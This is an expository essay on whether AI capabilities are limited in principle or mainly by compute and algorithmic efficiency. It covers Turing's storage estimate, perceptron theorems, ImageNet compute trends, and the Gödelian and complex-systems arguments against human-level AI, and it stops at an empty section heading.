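# Are AI capabilities limited in principle, or mainly by compute and efficiency?

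## What it means for a limit to be one of principle or one of cost

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. People have disagreed about its limits since the field began. Some hold that certain abilities are out of reach for machines of a given kind, however large they are. Others hold that the same abilities are only expensive, and that machines will have them once computation is cheap enough or somebody finds a more efficient method. The difference matters a lot to forecasters, because a larger budget or falling prices can overcome a limit of cost but not one of principle.

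In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made an early case that machine intelligence was limited by resources rather than in principle. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing well took more than 10^9 binary digits of storage, which is 125 megabytes. A store of 10^7 was practicable at the time, and he thought the machines were probably fast enough already. That left the programming. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 10^9). He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making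 the right identification after five minutes. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument for this prediction, but later readers can check his estimate because every term in it is a quantity of storage, speed, labour or time.

### Five kinds of limit

People use the word "limit" for at least five different situations:

1. **No program can compute the answer.** A software company would like a tool that inspects any program and always reports correctly whether it will run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no such tool can exist.
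2. **The resources grow exponentially with the problem.** A delivery driver with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second needs 77 years to try them all. With 25 stops it needs about 490 million years.
3. **One design cannot represent the answer.** A greenhouse alarm should sound when the air is too cold and also when it is too hot. A device with a single temperature threshold cannot do this at any setting.
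4. **The available data cannot teach it.** Nobody can learn to tell patients' blood groups from records that hold only their height and weight.
5. **It costs too much today.** Turing's 10^9 binary digits were out of reach in 1950. A 32-gigabyte memory card now holds 256 times as much.

A limit in principle is set by logic, mathematics or physics, and no budget can remove it. A limit of cost is set by the compute, energy, data, time or money that a task takes with known methods. A claim that a limit is one of principle must specify the class of machines and the task, as the greenhouse alarm shows. No device with one threshold can do the alarm's task, but a device with two can.

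The driver's problem is harder to classify. There are better methods than trying every order, and they work well on many real routes, but the time every known method takes still grows exponentially in the worst case. Nobody has proved that a method without this growth is impossible. Whether one exists is a form of the P versus NP question, a famous open problem in computer science.

An apparent shortage of data can turn out to be a shortage of computation. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another, and he defied anyone to learn from the replies how to predict new ones. The program used only 1,000 units of storage. If those units were binary digits, about nineteen replies carry as much information as the whole program and should come close to determining it. But the learner would still have to search through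 up to 2^1,000 candidate programs for one that fits, and more replies would hardly help with that.

### A table with every conversation in it

Calling a task "possible in principle" can mean very little, as a thought experiment in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) shows. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argued that because people judge each other to be conscious after short exchanges, some finite number of bits is always enough for that judgment. He generously allowed 10^20. A hypothetical table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each. A machine that only looked up its replies in the table would do as well in Turing's game as that person. Because the table is finite, the task is computable, so no theorem about uncomputable problems can show that a machine must fail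 a test of bounded length.

The table is also far too big to build. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. That makes 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,700, possible conversations of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, about as many as the entries needed to cover every conversation of 17 tokens. Even if the table left out gibberish and only two continuations made sense at each point, it would still need about 10^301 entries for conversations of 1,000 tokens.

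*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that such tables use enough memory to reduce computing to a minimum, and for that reason dismisses them as irrelevant to the study of minds. Aaronson concluded instead that anyone who says a machine cannot pass the test has to make a claim about resources. The coherent version of that claim is that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program can do much better than the giant table. In 2011 he saw no compelling evidence for this, and little hope of proving it even if it were true.

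There is now good evidence against it for short conversations. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people talked for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73 per cent of the tests and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. LLaMa's 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits at 16 digits each, whereas a table for only 100 tokens would need 10^470 entries.

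Two results make me cautious about relying on the five-minute test for much more than this.

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed as human 23 per cent of the time in the same experiment, not far below the 30 per cent that Turing's forecast required. When Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Temtsin used GPT-4, an older model, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. Neither measures how the necessary resources grow as conversations get longer.

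Exponential growth blurs the distinction between limits of principle and limits of cost. Suppose storage doubled every two years without end. Each additional token multiplies the size of the table by 50,000, so storage would need almost sixteen doublings, or 31 years, to accommodate it. The table is logically possible, but a storage requirement that grows this fast acts as a limit of principle. How fast the exponential grows still matters. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would in practice beat one taking n^10,000, even though only the first is exponential.

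A limit of principle may also matter less than a limit of cost. No mechanical procedure can sort all mathematical statements into those that a given formal system proves, those it disproves and those it leaves undecided. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked about the narrower problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can settle that by trying all 2^n strings, though for n = 1,000 this would take longer than the universe will last. If a fast method existed, Gödel wrote, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The impossibility theorem would then have little practical importance, though it would still be true.

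### What the universal approximation theorem leaves out

Neural networks, the machines behind most current AI, have their own result about what is possible in principle. A simple network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = β₁G(w₁·x + b₁) + … + β_qG(w_q·x + b_q)

Each of the q hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs x, adds a constant b, and passes the result through a "squashing" function G, which rises from 0 to 1. The network then sums the units' outputs, weighted by β. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that networks of this form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if q is large enough.

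The reason is easy to see with a single input. A steep squashing function is nearly a step, and a step up followed by a step down makes a block. A row of blocks of the right heights follows any curve, as a bar chart does, and narrower blocks follow it more closely.

The theorem guarantees that some network exists but, as Hornik and his co-authors pointed out, does not give its size. They also showed that a network with n hidden units can match any n input–output pairs exactly. Such a network is again a lookup table, with one unit per entry, and for conversations of 1,000 tokens it would need 10^4,700 units. Networks in use work with vastly fewer, and the theorem does not explain why.

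The theorem also doesn't cover training, the process that adjusts the weights until the network fits its examples. A good setting of the weights may exist without any feasible search finding it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the same worry about Turing's game, where an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Fleuret notes in a course handout, *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, that the theorem lets one make the error on the training examples as low as one likes but implies nothing about the error on other examples. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or an input that does not determine the answer. The patients' blood groups are an example of the third cause.

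### Measuring the cost

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures a language model's loss as cross-entropy per token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of one half, the loss on that token is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it gave that token a probability of one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. Even the best possible model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable.

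A small model with a billion parameters might read 20 billion tokens in training. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Writing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP, and the training run uses as much compute as 60 million such replies. If researchers find a method that reaches the same loss with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If they then use the original 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP with the new method, their effective compute is 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

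*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines it as the physical FLOP that the same performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. The single figure is convenient, but it combines spending on compute with improvements in algorithms, and the gain from a new method can depend on the scale at which people use it.

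The physical compute used in the largest training runs has grown from about 10^18 FLOP in 2010 to nearly 10^27 now, according to Poleg's *The 50 Words That Explain AI*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives a compatible figure, likely above 10^26 in 2025. A billionfold increase is enough to remove many limits of cost, but it would lengthen the conversations in the lookup table by less than two tokens.

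### Three questions for any claimed limit

What exactly did someone claim, and about which machines and which task? Did more compute, a different design, better data or a more efficient method move the limit, or did nothing move it? What should a forecaster have concluded from the evidence at the time?

Turing predicted that by about 2000 a digital computer with 10^9 binary digits of storage would play his imitation game passably. Models did not clearly pass until about 25 years after that, and LLaMa's storage is about 6,500 times his figure, though a smaller model might also pass. Success took much more compute and a change of method, as developers trained the models on text instead of writing their rules by hand. Turing partly expected this change, since he thought that sixty programmers working for fifty years would be too slow and proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. A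 forecaster in 1950 had good reason to accept his view that no known principle stood in the way, but much less reason to trust his storage figure. The estimates of the brain's capacity that he cited ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and assumed that the game needed only a small part of that capacity. LLaMa's 6.5 × 10^12 falls near the middle of the range.

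## Image recognition, from the perceptron's proven limits to cheap classifiers

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. In the 1960s it attracted two arguments about the limits of machines, which are often mentioned together but have little in common. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not recognise patterns as people do, and he was wrong. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved theorems about one simple kind of machine. The theorems are still true, but they rule out much less than many readers thought.

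### Dreyfus and the list of traits

Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* with the programs of the day, some of which could transcribe hand-sent Morse code or learn hand-printed letters. No versatile print reader existed, although one researcher had predicted in 1957 that a device able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away.

Dreyfus blamed computers' difficulty with recognising patterns on their method. He assumed that a program must check each pattern against a list of explicit traits, such as identifying a triangle by its three sides. People recognise a figure without such a list, even when it is skewed, incomplete or noisy. They use more cues than anyone could write down, and a program that searched through all those cues would slow to a halt as the number of patterns grew. Some cues exist only in context, as the look of a person's eyes depends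 on the face around them. Members of a group may also share no single trait, like relatives who resemble one another in overlapping ways.

He sorted intelligent activities into four areas. His table lists "None" as the kind of program available for the area that includes recognising "varied and distorted patterns", and he called that whole area "totally intractable" for digital computers. He thought progress would require a different sort of machine, and that the brain was its only existing prototype.

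This claim is about a specific class of machines and a specific task, but its support was weaker. Dreyfus relied on a survey of stalled programs and on the premise about lists of traits, which he kept when he expanded the paper into a book in 1972. He acknowledged that he could not easily satisfy anyone who wanted an a priori proof. The premise is also false, because a digital computer can simulate a network that adds up thousands of weak cues at once, using weights that no programmer chose and that nobody can read as a list of traits.

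Dreyfus later accepted much of this. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he aimed his criticism at "Good Old-Fashioned AI", meaning programs built from facts and explicit rules, and excluded simulated neural networks. His forecast did well for rule-based programs. Someone reading him in 1965 would have been right to bet against hand-written rules for vision, but had no good evidence for betting against every program a digital computer could run.

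### Why one threshold cannot compute XOR

The machine that Minsky and Papert studied goes back to Frank Rosenblatt, who in the late 1950s wanted a device that would learn to tell patterns apart by itself. Its basic part is a threshold unit. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and outputs 0 otherwise. Learning consists of adjusting the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b.

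XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A single unit that computes it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- for inputs 0 and 0, output 0: b ≤ 0
- for inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ + b > 0
- for inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ + b > 0
- for inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no training method or amount of compute will find weights that work. The greenhouse alarm with one temperature threshold fails for the same reason.

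But three units are enough. The first outputs h₁, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, and this happens when at least one input is 1. The second outputs h₂, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, and this happens when both inputs are 1. The third, the output unit, computes y, which is 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
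| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) went well beyond XOR. Their perceptron has a "retina" of points, each black or white. Each unit in a first layer takes input from some of the points, and one output unit takes a weighted sum of the first layer's results. Parity is whether the number of black points is odd, so XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if it has units that take input from the whole retina.

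A perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one of its units takes input from all of them. Suppose no unit takes input from more than k points. Rearranging the points does not change parity, so averaging a working perceptron's weights over all rearrangements gives another perceptron that works. Its final sum depends only on the number m of black points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For parity, this polynomial must be negative at m = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and keep alternating up to m = n. A polynomial that changes sign n times has degree at least n, so k must be at least n. With two points, this is the XOR result again, because units that each take input from one point give a straight line, which cannot go from negative to positive and back.

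The theorem is about how many points each unit receives as input and has little to do with the number of units. If each unit can receive every point, parity is easy to compute. One unit fires when at least one point is black, another when at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their results. The XOR network above does this for n = 2. A retina of 1,000 points needs 1,000 such units and a million connections. With more layers, no unit needs more than two inputs. XOR networks can combine the points in pairs, then the results in pairs, like a knockout tournament. For 1,024 points this takes 1,023 XOR networks, or 3,069 units in 20 layers.

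It is harder to tell whether the black points are connected, meaning that they form a single piece. According to Minsky, a perceptron needs either one unit that takes the whole picture as input and solves the problem by itself, or exponentially many units that each take in only part of the picture. He also believed, though he admitted he had no decent proof, that networks with more layers would fail too unless they had about as many layers as there were points.

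That belief was too strong. A network can start with a table of which black points touch. Combining the table with itself shows which points are within two steps of each other, and doing so again shows which are within four. For a million points, 20 rounds are enough, and each round takes only a couple of layers. But done in the obvious way, each round also takes about 10^18 units, so the network would be shallow but impractically wide. An ordinary program can settle the question in a few million steps by spreading from one point to its neighbours, as the paint-bucket tool in drawing software does.

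Like the universal approximation theorem, these results don't address training, and in 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train deeper networks. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, the result reached funding agencies as the simple message that perceptrons don't work. Papert joked about the book's reputation in *One AI or Many?*, with a parable in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

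A careful reader in 1969 should have given up on using one-layer perceptrons to recognize properties of a whole picture and started watching for a way to train deeper ones. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) note in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that Minsky and Papert mentioned longer chains of intermediate units as a way around the difficulty. Thompson and colleagues attribute the abandonment of much of this work to a shortage of computing power. If they are right, that shortage caused much of the setback that people usually blame on the theorems.

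### Backpropagation, graphics chips and a million photographs

The training method that caught on in the 1980s was backpropagation. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually changes nothing and gives the learner no hint. Backpropagation needs units with a smooth response, such as the squashing functions in the universal approximation theorem. The network's error E then changes smoothly with every weight w, and training repeats the step

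w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

where η is a small number. The slope ∂E/∂w measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Working backwards from the output, the chain rule of calculus gives the slopes for all the weights at about twice the cost of running the network once. Testing each weight separately would take a million runs for a million weights.

Minsky objected that a method of this kind can get stuck on a local peak, a setting that no small change improves even though better settings exist. That can happen, but it has not stopped very large networks from training well. Interest in the method was strong, and Dreyfus reports that a two-volume work on the new networks had 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale in 1986.

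Neural networks didn't beat other methods at recognising photographs until 2012. Hardware had improved roughly 50,000-fold in the decades after *Perceptrons*, by a measure that Thompson and colleagues cite, and networks had grown in proportion. But researchers in 2009 still called them too slow for large-scale applications. Running them on graphics processing units (GPUs) sped them up 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012.

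Image datasets also grew over the same few years. An earlier contest had supplied about 20,000 images in 20 classes. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, had more than 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its organisers collected the images from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to label them. The contest's usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is missing from a program's five best guesses. The 2010 winner fed hand-designed features into a standard statistical classifier and had an error of 28.2 per cent. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with AlexNet, a deep network trained on two GPUs for five or six days. Its error was 16.4 per cent, and most later entrants also used deep networks.

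A different design made the task possible, backpropagation made the design trainable, and data and chips made the training worthwhile. Data and chips arrived almost together, so it's hard to separate their contributions. But depth and backpropagation were both old ideas by 2012. Anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 2009 would have mistaken a shortage of computation and labelled pictures for a weakness of the method.

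### AlexNet's accuracy for a forty-fourth of the compute

Once a machine can do something, the compute needed to do it can fall quickly. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute networks needed to reach 79.1 per cent top-5 accuracy, the level that their own copy of AlexNet reached. They compared 16 networks, mostly by training public versions with little tuning, and counted the operations each needed. Six of the 16, including AlexNet, held the efficiency record at some point.

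The saving has two parts. A network may need fewer epochs, which are passes through the training images, or fewer operations in each epoch.

| Network | Year | Saving in epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
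| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images. Multiplying these figures, then tripling the result to allow for the backward pass, gives about 2.7 × 10^17 operations. EfficientNet-b0 used 0.39 billion operations per image and four epochs, or about 6 × 10^15 operations in total. The number of operations required halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have cut the cost of each operation by a factor of 11, which multiplies the saving from needing fewer operations.

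Hernandez and Brown credit several changes: sparser connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, rescaling of signals between layers, automated search for good designs, and networks of a more suitable size. They did not isolate the contribution of each. They also did not count the compute used to develop a design, which can be large when the search is automated.

I trust the rate implied by the 44-fold gain to within a factor of two or so, for this task. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent after only 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls the size of the training steps often improved the newer networks' figures by a factor of two to four. The 44 may also be too low, because the newer networks were not designed for this modest target and the comparison excludes AlexNet's own advance. For the higher accuracy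 of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, the gain was tenfold in four years, nearly the same rate. Machine translation improved faster, and language models have been measured separately. Even so, the Biological Anchors forecast of when transformative AI would arrive drew on the ImageNet figure.

The dollar cost fell more steeply. In a public competition, the cost of training a model to ResNet-50's accuracy went from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, because of better use of chips and cheaper cloud computing as well as better algorithms.

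### The price of a lower error

Thompson and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to beat the best previous results. They reviewed 1,058 papers on image recognition and four other tasks, and compared each system's error with the computation it used. Many papers reported too little detail, so the researchers used two measures: the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time.

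They began with a theoretical minimum for compute. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the network has to grow along with the data, training compute grows with the square of the data, and halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute. Compute therefore rises at least with the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

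Real networks did worse. Across 51 ImageNet networks, operations per pass rose with about the ninth power of performance, with a 95 per cent interval from the seventh power to almost the fourteenth. Hardware burden, available for only 13 networks, rose with about the fourteenth power. The best error at the time was 11.5 per cent, this time counting only a program's first guess. The choice of power makes an enormous difference to what comes next:

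| Power | Basis | Compute to halve the error | To go from 11.5% to 5% | To go from 11.5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 16 times | 28 times | 17,000 times |
| 9 | operations per pass, 51 networks | 512 times | 1,800 times | 3.5 × 10^9 times |
| 14 | hardware burden, 13 networks | 16,000 times | 120,000 times | 7 × 10^14 times |

The published projections match the bottom row. They start from the best result at the time, which required about 10^23 FLOP and a million dollars. Reducing the error to 5 per cent would require 10^28 FLOP and cost $100 billion. Reducing it to 1 per cent would require 10^37 FLOP and cost $10^20, roughly a million times the world's yearly economic output. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well, but it projected that even 5 per cent would require 10^36 FLOP.

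Thompson and colleagues offered these sums to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not because they expected anyone to pay them. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends". This limit is one of cost, and it depends on the assumption that algorithms stay fixed. Yet they estimate in the same paper that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gap would close in 15 years, or in about 22 at Hernandez and Brown's rate. Both figures could be optimistic, since it may be easier to reproduce old results with less compute than to set new records.

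Later results took less compute than the curves predicted. Google's CoCa model reached an error of 9.0 per cent in 2022 after about five days of training on 2,048 TPU v4 chips. At the chips' peak speed, that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, two or three times the 2020 figure. The ninth-power curve predicted about nine times the 2020 compute, and the fourteenth-power curve about 30 times. One model isn't enough to determine which power is right, and the starting figure is rounded. CoCa also benefited from a new design and from more data, having learned from billions of images, many with captions from the web.

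Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for scoring, are wrong. A program that named every picture correctly would be marked wrong on those images. To get its error rate below the 5 per cent target, a program would probably have to learn the labellers' mistakes, so extra compute brings little real improvement at that point.

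The amount of computation that looked prohibitive in 2020 now looks less so. Today's largest training runs use about a tenth of the computation projected for a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, though they train general-purpose models rather than ImageNet classifiers. A forecaster in 2020 should have concluded from the paper that adding computation alone was a poor way to improve image recognition. The dollar figures deserved much less weight, because they were based on 13 networks and on the assumption that algorithms would not improve.

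### Where recognition still goes wrong

Dreyfus had expected neural networks to fail too, because he thought they would not generalise as people do. He described an army network that seemed to detect tanks in a forest but had only learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story is probably a legend, but the weakness is real. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance dropped by 45 per cent on pictures that did not follow photographers' usual habits, such as showing an object from a familiar angle. Another group found drops of 11 to 14 per cent even on new test sets that imitated the old ones.

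Newer models that read both pictures and text can make a related mistake. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or a three-stripe sports logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models had no trouble with the ordinary versions, but they were right only about 17 per cent of the time on the altered ones, where they tended to give the usual number. Models have improved a great deal since then and may now do better on these pictures.

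A multilayer network can count a handful of legs, so no theorem rules this out. More compute and more photographs of ordinary dogs might not help, however, because they also strengthen the association between dogs and four legs. Training on pictures that contradict this association seems more promising.

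## Proofs that human-level AI is impossible or intractable

Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to one simple machine, and adding layers gets around them. Theorems about a single later design, such as the transformer behind today's language models, can likewise be avoided by changing the design. A few writers have argued more broadly that no computer, or no machine that learns from data, could match a human mind, whatever its design and however good its chips. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts such arguments by the obstacle they propose. Human-level language might be uncomputable, computable but far too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what a network can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Guerzhoy concludes that many arguments that seem to be about another obstacle are actually about learning.

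### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books from 1989 onwards. Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it.

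Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is a piece of arithmetic, so F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then contradict itself. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas's argument runs as follows:

1. A machine follows rules, so all the mathematics it can ever prove belongs to some formal system F.
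2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So for any machine there is something a mathematician can do that it cannot, and no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The usual reply is that premise 3 assumes too much. Gödel's proof shows the mathematician that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove this. She may be confident that a small, familiar system is consistent, but the argument requires a system that matches all of her mathematical ability, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

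People have no guarantee that their reasoning is consistent. In 1902, a volume of Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic was at the printer's when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that its axioms contradicted one another. Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas: either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas cannot think. Premise 2 also does not restrict today's AI systems. A language model makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself, so a theorem about consistent systems does not limit what it can write. It can state G as a well-supported belief, much as a person would.

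AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), and in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. These proofs do not refute Lucas and Penrose, because any result with a proof is a theorem of some formal system, and their argument never ruled out a machine finding such a theorem.

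The results do undermine a conclusion that people often drew from the argument, that deep proofs require an insight machines lack. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose suggested thinking may be a kind of computation that no ordinary computer can perform. Even if he is right, finding these proofs did not require that kind of computation. For a while, the roles in Lucas's story were even reversed. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had certified some of the October results, but Aaronson wrote the next day that hardly any human seemed to have understood any of them. Anyone who accepts such a certificate trusts that Lean's rules are consistent, which neither people nor Lean can prove using those rules alone.

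This argument gave a forecaster in 1961 or 1989 no reason to expect that machines would fail at any particular piece of mathematics that people can do. Gödel had asked a more useful question in a 1956 letter, about how much computing time it takes to find a proof of a given length.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. Their target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a computer scientist at Smith's own university, sets out their argument roughly like this:

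1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
4. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict them.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in this sense, has parts that depend on each other, behaviour that changes with context and history, and a range of possible states that does not stay fixed. Organisms, weather and turbulent water are examples.

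Rapaport largely accepts premise 1, but points out that it refers to the brain's *functions*, which something other than a brain might carry out. He grants premise 2 for the sake of argument. He adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on calls complex systems "algorithmic", and that their own definition comes close to simply stipulating that such systems are unpredictable.

His objection to premise 3 depends on the difference between emulating and simulating. An emulation copies the internal procedure, while a simulation only has to get the same results. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild doing long multiplication without emulating the child. AGI researchers mostly need results, and the results only have to fall within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith ask for much more. For example, they want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which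 no human driver is.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, in which Rapaport finds two meanings of "cannot". The epistemic meaning is that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and the logical meaning is that no method for doing so could exist. Turing's result about programs that run forever is a logical impossibility, because he derived a contradiction from the assumption that a perfect checking program exists. Landgrebe and Smith also describe their result as a mathematical impossibility, but they give no such derivation. They survey existing methods, find them inadequate, and cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the claim that no better mathematics will come. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

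In 2023, Rapaport thought that programs like ChatGPT only appeared to understand language, and that AGI would need to combine statistical learning with explicit reasoning. His objections to the premises don't depend on these views.

Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), three days after OpenAI released its 372 results. They say that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system. They do not say that its workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Obtaining this information for a brain would mean describing about 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

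They also say that learning from data will not fill the gap, because minds and their surroundings are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is equally likely to grow by 50 per cent or shrink by 40 per cent each round. The average across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, people who began with $100 hold about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous sums, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

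The standard guarantee that a model with low training error will also do well on new data assumes that both sets of data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human behaviour because the distribution keeps changing.

They are right about the guarantee, but a system can work without one. A non-ergodic process can also be easy to model. For example, a single line of code simulates Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. The human brain is a harder problem for them. They regard it as entirely material and hold that it responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". So a physical system can cope with a changing world without an exact model of it. Unless premise 3 is true, the lack of an exact model of the brain is no reason to think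 that engineers cannot build another such system.

In their restated argument, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. They distrust benchmark scores because the answers often leak into that material. An OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark supports this distrust. It found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. But the proof of an open conjecture could not have leaked, because it did not yet exist, so the October proofs are the kind of output that the prediction rules out.

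Forecasters should have read the book as a warning about known methods. Models do get worse when conditions change, as the image classifiers did on new photographs, but researchers can measure that drop in performance and can reduce it.

### Van Rooij's theorem about learning from human behaviour

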